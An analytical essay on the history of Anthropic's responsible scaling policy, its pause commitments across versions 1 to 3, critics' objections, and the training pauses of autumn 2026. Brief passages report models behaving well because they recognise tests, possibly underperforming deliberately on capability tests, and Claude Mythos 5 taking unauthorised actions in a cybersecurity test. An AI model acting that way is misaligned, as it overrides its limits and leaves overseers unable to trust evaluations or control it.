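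Paul Christiano thought a broader pause would be safer than scaling policies alone. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where the idea of scaling policies originated, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that very good policies might cut the risk from AI tenfold. A lasting, global, enforced pause that included hardware would cut it further, but he considered this politically difficult and costly. He was less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West, because chips would keep accumulating, so progress could be faster afterwards, and development might move to countries with laxer rules.

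Holden Karnofsky went further in *We're not ready* (2023), writing that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, possibly for decades. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. Karnofsky did not yet work at Anthropic, as thezvi notes, but he was married to its president and disclosed a financial interest through her.

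He supported scaling policies as a compromise. People who thought the dangers were distant or small would reject an immediate pause, but they might agree that certain test results would justify one. Once they accepted this, others could argue for stricter conditions. He also wanted regulation to go beyond what companies imposed on themselves.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) angrily accused many people in AI safety of lying. They argued that these people privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, but publicly praised scaling policies because a stop seemed infeasible. They also wrote that people in their meetings with politicians and investors cited the apparent support for scaling as a reason to ignore calls for a stop.

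The accusation doesn't fit Christiano or Karnofsky, who both published their preference for a broader pause that month. Replying to *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, Christiano wrote that he had often said slower development would be safer. It also isn't dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy, which one reader compared to asking for a $15 minimum wage while openly preferring $20.

Leahy and Alfour had a better point about the effect on politicians. When the chief executive of a leading developer calls a moratorium extreme, and the company's experts who are more sympathetic to the idea spend their time promoting something else, politicians will reasonably conclude that few experts want one.

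### The promise to define ASL-4

Many of these critics objected that Anthropic had put off defining the most important levels. The ASL-3 rules dealt mainly with misuse and early signs of autonomy. Rules for models that might escape human control would come with ASL-4, which Anthropic had promised to define before training an ASL-3 model. Amodei repeated at Bletchley that the company must define ASL-4 "rigorously" by then.

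In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between a critic and a supporter with reservations, both called this part of the policy an IOU. The supporter gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of producing ASL-4 tests and reasonably specific safeguards within two years, provided no model reached ASL-3 first. The critic roughly agreed, but worried that in the other 40% of cases people might stop pressing Anthropic because of a promise it never kept, and that by the time they noticed, many of them would depend on AI companies for their careers.

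Some critics who noticed that Anthropic had dropped the promise in version 2.1 accused the company of having no definition of ASL-4. Hubinger called this false, and at least one critic apologised. The policy specified two thresholds, CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and AI R&D-4 (automated research), and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release.

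Hubinger was right about the weapons threshold. Anthropic expected models that crossed it to need ASL-4 safeguards, though it had not yet described them in any detail. His other example, AI R&D-4, was weaker because that threshold required only ASL-3 security, despite its name. Several readers pointed this out, and Hubinger agreed that the terminology was confusing. Anthropic evidently shared the confusion, since its pilot report on sabotage risk (Anthropic, 2025) still called it the "ASL-4 AI R&D" threshold.

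*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the original promise covered warning tests as well as thresholds. The thresholds that Hubinger cited were high-level descriptions of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had therefore kept part of its promise and cancelled the rest.

One critic made the more practical objection that Anthropic could have required ASL-3 protections at version 2's checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks. This would have given staff some practice responding to an automation threshold before they faced models able to replace entry-level researchers.

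### How the argument has aged

In early 2025, a reviewer returned to *RSPs are pauses done right* and found most of it reasonable, but not the title. The reviewer thought companies were unlikely to stay paused on their own until they reached a reasonable level of safety, so voluntary policies were not pauses done right, though policies that governments enforced, preferably internationally, might be. The reviewer also no longer thought it likely that 80% of companies would adopt good policies in the time available, or that durable American regulation would follow even if they did.

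Hubinger answered that he had emphasised regulation about as strongly as he could, since government action was essential to his plan. The reviewer accepted this but still thought the post should have said directly that voluntary policies wouldn't suffice. The reviewer seems right, because Hubinger's plan depended on law and his title mentioned only the policies.

Hubinger's distinction between ability and intent has held up well. Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave well for that reason, which makes tests of intent even less reliable. Capability tests could also be affected if a model deliberately underperforms. Fine-tuning should make this harder, but his confidence in capability tests now needs more support than it did in 2023. The supporter in the 2023 dialogue had already called interference by models a big problem and suggested first testing whether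 a model was capable of it.

The plan to require understanding has fared worse. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic chose a written argument instead of a test of how well it understood its model. It tried that approach in the 2025 sabotage report, which was reviewed by METR and by the internal stress-testing team that Hubinger led. Outside review is an improvement on the 2023 policy, but a persuasive report is not the strict requirement he had in mind. Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, also removed the promise to stop unilaterally if the safeguards were missing.

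Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026) warns that heavier use of one recent technique would probably make that reasoning less useful for monitoring, and suggests that laws may be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

Governments have turned part of the idea into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. The framework doesn't have to include a pause. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring one, because its signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. However, signing is voluntary, and developers judge the risks themselves.

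## Whether Anthropic would pause if its competitors did not

Anthropic's policy began with a unilateral promise to pause, meaning one that held whatever other developers did. By February 2026, only competitor-contingent promises were left, which hold only if rivals are in a stated position, such as clearly behind. The difference matters most when a rival is close, because that is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

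### Rivals in versions 1 and 2

In a footnote to version 1 of the policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI. A model could drop to a lower safety level if defences improved or if the dangerous information became easy to find elsewhere, but not because other companies had released equally dangerous language models. Anthropic excluded that reason to avoid a "race to the bottom".

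Version 1 had one exception: Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with mediocre security would not come close to meeting this condition. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

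Version 2 had a much wider exception, in footnote 17. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

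This is close to the excuse that version 1 ruled out. The footnote was attached to the rule on policy changes, so the board would presumably have had to approve such a step. The changelog covers details as small as the interval between tests, but it doesn't mention under any version the footnote or the exception it added to the promise.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, it said the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

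Anthropic had hoped that crossed thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it will not persuade many of them if it is unsure whether a model has crossed one. This uncertainty is a good reason to stop relying on thresholds as a public warning, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because version 2 of the policy already required Anthropic to treat an unresolved case as though the model had crossed the threshold.

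The company had also expected more help from governments. In February it said that the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth, and that there was little federal interest in AI safety in the United States. This had changed by November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, cited a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that recommended outside evaluators for the whole industry.

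The higher safety levels were harder to meet because they involved protection against states, which one company might be unable to achieve alone. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years except a pause, potentially for years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly dropping the promise was better than defining the levels that way.

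### Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe

Anthropic's most general argument was that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. In version 3.0, Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

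A commenter under StanislavKrym's post about the November delay illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But it might also persuade others to slow down. If a general slowdown raised the probability to 95%, and Anthropic's stopping had a chance *p* of causing one, stopping would be the better choice when

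0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) > 0.80,

which means *p* has to be above 57%. Hardly anyone would put it that high. If the rivals' figure is 75% instead of 60%, however, *p* only has to exceed 25%. The conclusion depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors.

The argument for staying in the race is harder to make for a company that relaxes its own rules to keep up. One critic of version 3 objected that a developer is cautious only as long as it acts cautiously. If Anthropic moves as fast as a reckless rival, it loses some of the advantage that justified staying in the race. The argument also compares continuing with stopping permanently. A pause of a few months would set Anthropic back less, because it could still return to the race.

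Anthropic might not lose its influence if it paused alone. Amodei concedes that a company can encourage others to adopt good practices without being in the lead, though he thinks leading works better. In response, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces other companies to race as well, and he calls the safety standard it wants them to copy "woefully inadequate".

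Karnofsky doubted that a lone pause would alarm anyone. In the politics of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He also thought that the leader in a race is best placed to propose a draw. Still, he could imagine cases where pausing alone would be right, and had described some in a private document. He objected to promising such a pause in advance, because the right moment would depend on the political situation and on whom the evidence could convince.

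### What replaced the promise

Anthropic switched to using its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, to push staff to improve safeguards. Missing a goal does not require Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic promised only to report on its progress and to "strive to avoid" making goals easier simply because it could not meet them.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic may think the industry-wide risk from AI is high but want to proceed partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway. In that case, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both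 approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

Karnofsky expected these reports to be more candid than the old assessments, since admitting a high risk no longer triggers a pause. He is probably right about the incentive. But because a finding of high risk now has no fixed consequence, a reader can't infer from it that Anthropic will pause.

What remains of the pause rule is in Appendix A, which has three scenarios:

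- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Strong evidence shows that all developers who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument for their own models. Anthropic must then delay until it at least matches their overall reduction in risk.
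- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and its safeguards need a year, it can resume after four months at most. The second promise depends on every relevant competitor, so a single careless company near the front can cancel it. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is uncertain. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

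"Highly capable" is also a demanding term, and it refers only to the automation of research. Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If AI systems normally improve each year by the equivalent of 9 times more computing power, doubled progress would mean 81 times. A model that could help design new biological weapons would not trigger either duty to delay unless it also met this definition.

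On 2 April 2026, version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic fairly called the addition mostly a clarification, since version 3.0 had not forbidden other pauses and the new wording doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

### One case under all three versions

Suppose a model crosses a threshold during training. The weight security it needs is five months away, and a rival is two months behind.

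Under version 1, Anthropic stops training and examines the model. If the danger is real, training stays paused for five months. The rival catches up after two, and if it keeps going at the same speed, it is three months ahead when Anthropic resumes. The policy does not accept this as a reason to resume early. Anthropic could do so only by amending the policy or, in a true emergency, by using the exception concerning bad actors.

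Version 2 also stops the training at first, while Anthropic stores the weights in an isolated network or finds another interim measure. At two months away, the rival probably counts as about to pass the threshold. The pause continues if the rival has equivalent safeguards. If the rival lacks them and is a serious danger to the world as a result, Anthropic may lower its own requirement and resume training.

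Version 3's requirements depend on which threshold the model has crossed. If the model has become useful for making weapons, Anthropic must maintain its existing protections and report the risk, but Appendix A does not require a delay. If the model can automate research, the rival is too close for Anthropic to count as clearly ahead, so Anthropic has to pause only if it has strong evidence that this rival, and any other company about to build such a model, is careful.

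| Version | The rival is careful | The rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | Pause |
| 2 | Pause | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirement |
| 3, weapons threshold | No duty to pause | No duty to pause |
| 3, research threshold | Pause until Anthropic matches the rival | No duty to pause |

One advantage of version 3's rule for research is that a rival can slow Anthropic down by proving that the rival's safeguards are good. But if several companies are close to the lead, more than one would have to prove this, and each would have to reveal a good deal about its security.

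### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop scaling policies in 2023, wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of the policies' main goals. He had wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to copy and build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal had suggested an escape clause in case careless developers rushed ahead. A company that used the clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

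He conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its competitors did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in the AI safety community, replied that Anthropic employees had directly told him more than a dozen times that the company had made this commitment. He had been asking them whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, they contrasted that promise with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to. Habryka argued that if the commitment to pause had depended on other companies, the policy could have said so.

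One critic, though not Habryka, accused Karnofsky of inconsistency, citing an essay in which Karnofsky had written that companies would delay development "if needed". But the same essay recommended an escape clause.

The text of version 1 supports Habryka. It contained an exception for rogue states but none for competitors, and in a footnote Anthropic rejected the argument that other companies' dangerous models could justify its own. Karnofsky's and METR's intentions don't change what Anthropic published. Version 2 is less clear because it contained an escape clause, though many readers could have missed it.

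Evan Hubinger, who had defended the policy in 2023, stood by his statement that it made the conditions for a pause clear. He said that Anthropic's later change to those conditions was a separate matter. A critic answered that the policy had never included the decisive condition, which was that Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. If they did not, the critic argued, they would rewrite the policy.

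Karnofsky did not accept that Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked. He had begun pushing for version 3 in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work, which does show that revising the policy was difficult. But in that time Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 with the pause rule intact, while Karnofsky, one of its main advisers on the policy, was trying to remove it. Outsiders who relied on the rule in those months could hardly have known this. One critic said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen few specific examples.

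### The pauses of autumn 2026

At the start of September, within seven months of giving up the promise, Anthropic said that it had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The halt followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had disclosed a similar two-week pause in August, so Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to announce one.

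Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on all developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. He still rejected a complete stop. In the November sequel, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

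The sequel also disclosed that the delay in pretraining, meant for security and alignment work, would last at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei adds that no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Some readers were sceptical. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if the company used the announcement to disguise existing plans, an employee would probably expose it. Neither offered evidence, and to settle the question an outsider would need to know Anthropic's original training schedule.

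Even a genuine six-week delay in pretraining one model may slow AI progress by much less than six weeks, because the company can still improve its existing models and try new methods on smaller ones. But six weeks might be enough to fix a serious security weakness, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

### Whether any version would have required these pauses

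Version 3 was in force during both pauses but probably required neither. Appendix A doesn't cover incidents like the one in the British test. At the time of the November delay, Anthropic's rivals were only a few months behind, so it could hardly claim clear evidence that none of them would soon catch up. Anthropic also has not said that it had strong evidence that every relevant competitor had good safeguards.

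The earlier versions would not clearly have required the September pause. In version 1, Anthropic tied pauses to a model's capabilities, but the incident concerned a model's behavior. Anthropic also promised to monitor its most capable models for unexpected attempts to act in the world and to respond promptly, but it didn't say it would pause. Version 2 required a written case about misaligned goals for any model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If Mythos 5 had reached that level and the incident had undermined the case, Anthropic would have had to restrict further scaling.

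The November delay is harder to judge. Version 1 required forecasts of a model's abilities before each training run but explicitly made them non-binding, so Anthropic could have started in November and stopped when a test showed warning signs. Under version 2, if an existing model already needed better security than Anthropic had, the company could not have trained a more capable one until that security was ready, unless it used footnote 17. With protection against states as the standard, getting the security ready could have taken far longer than six weeks.

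The two pauses also don't show what Anthropic would do if it had to stop alone. OpenAI had paused some of its own training before Anthropic disclosed the first pause, and a commenter under StanislavKrym's post thought that further safety problems in the autumn had set OpenAI back by about as much time as Anthropic was now losing. Amodei has said that pretraining will begin in January at the earliest, and version 3.4 would not require a further delay just because the weight security work was unfinished.
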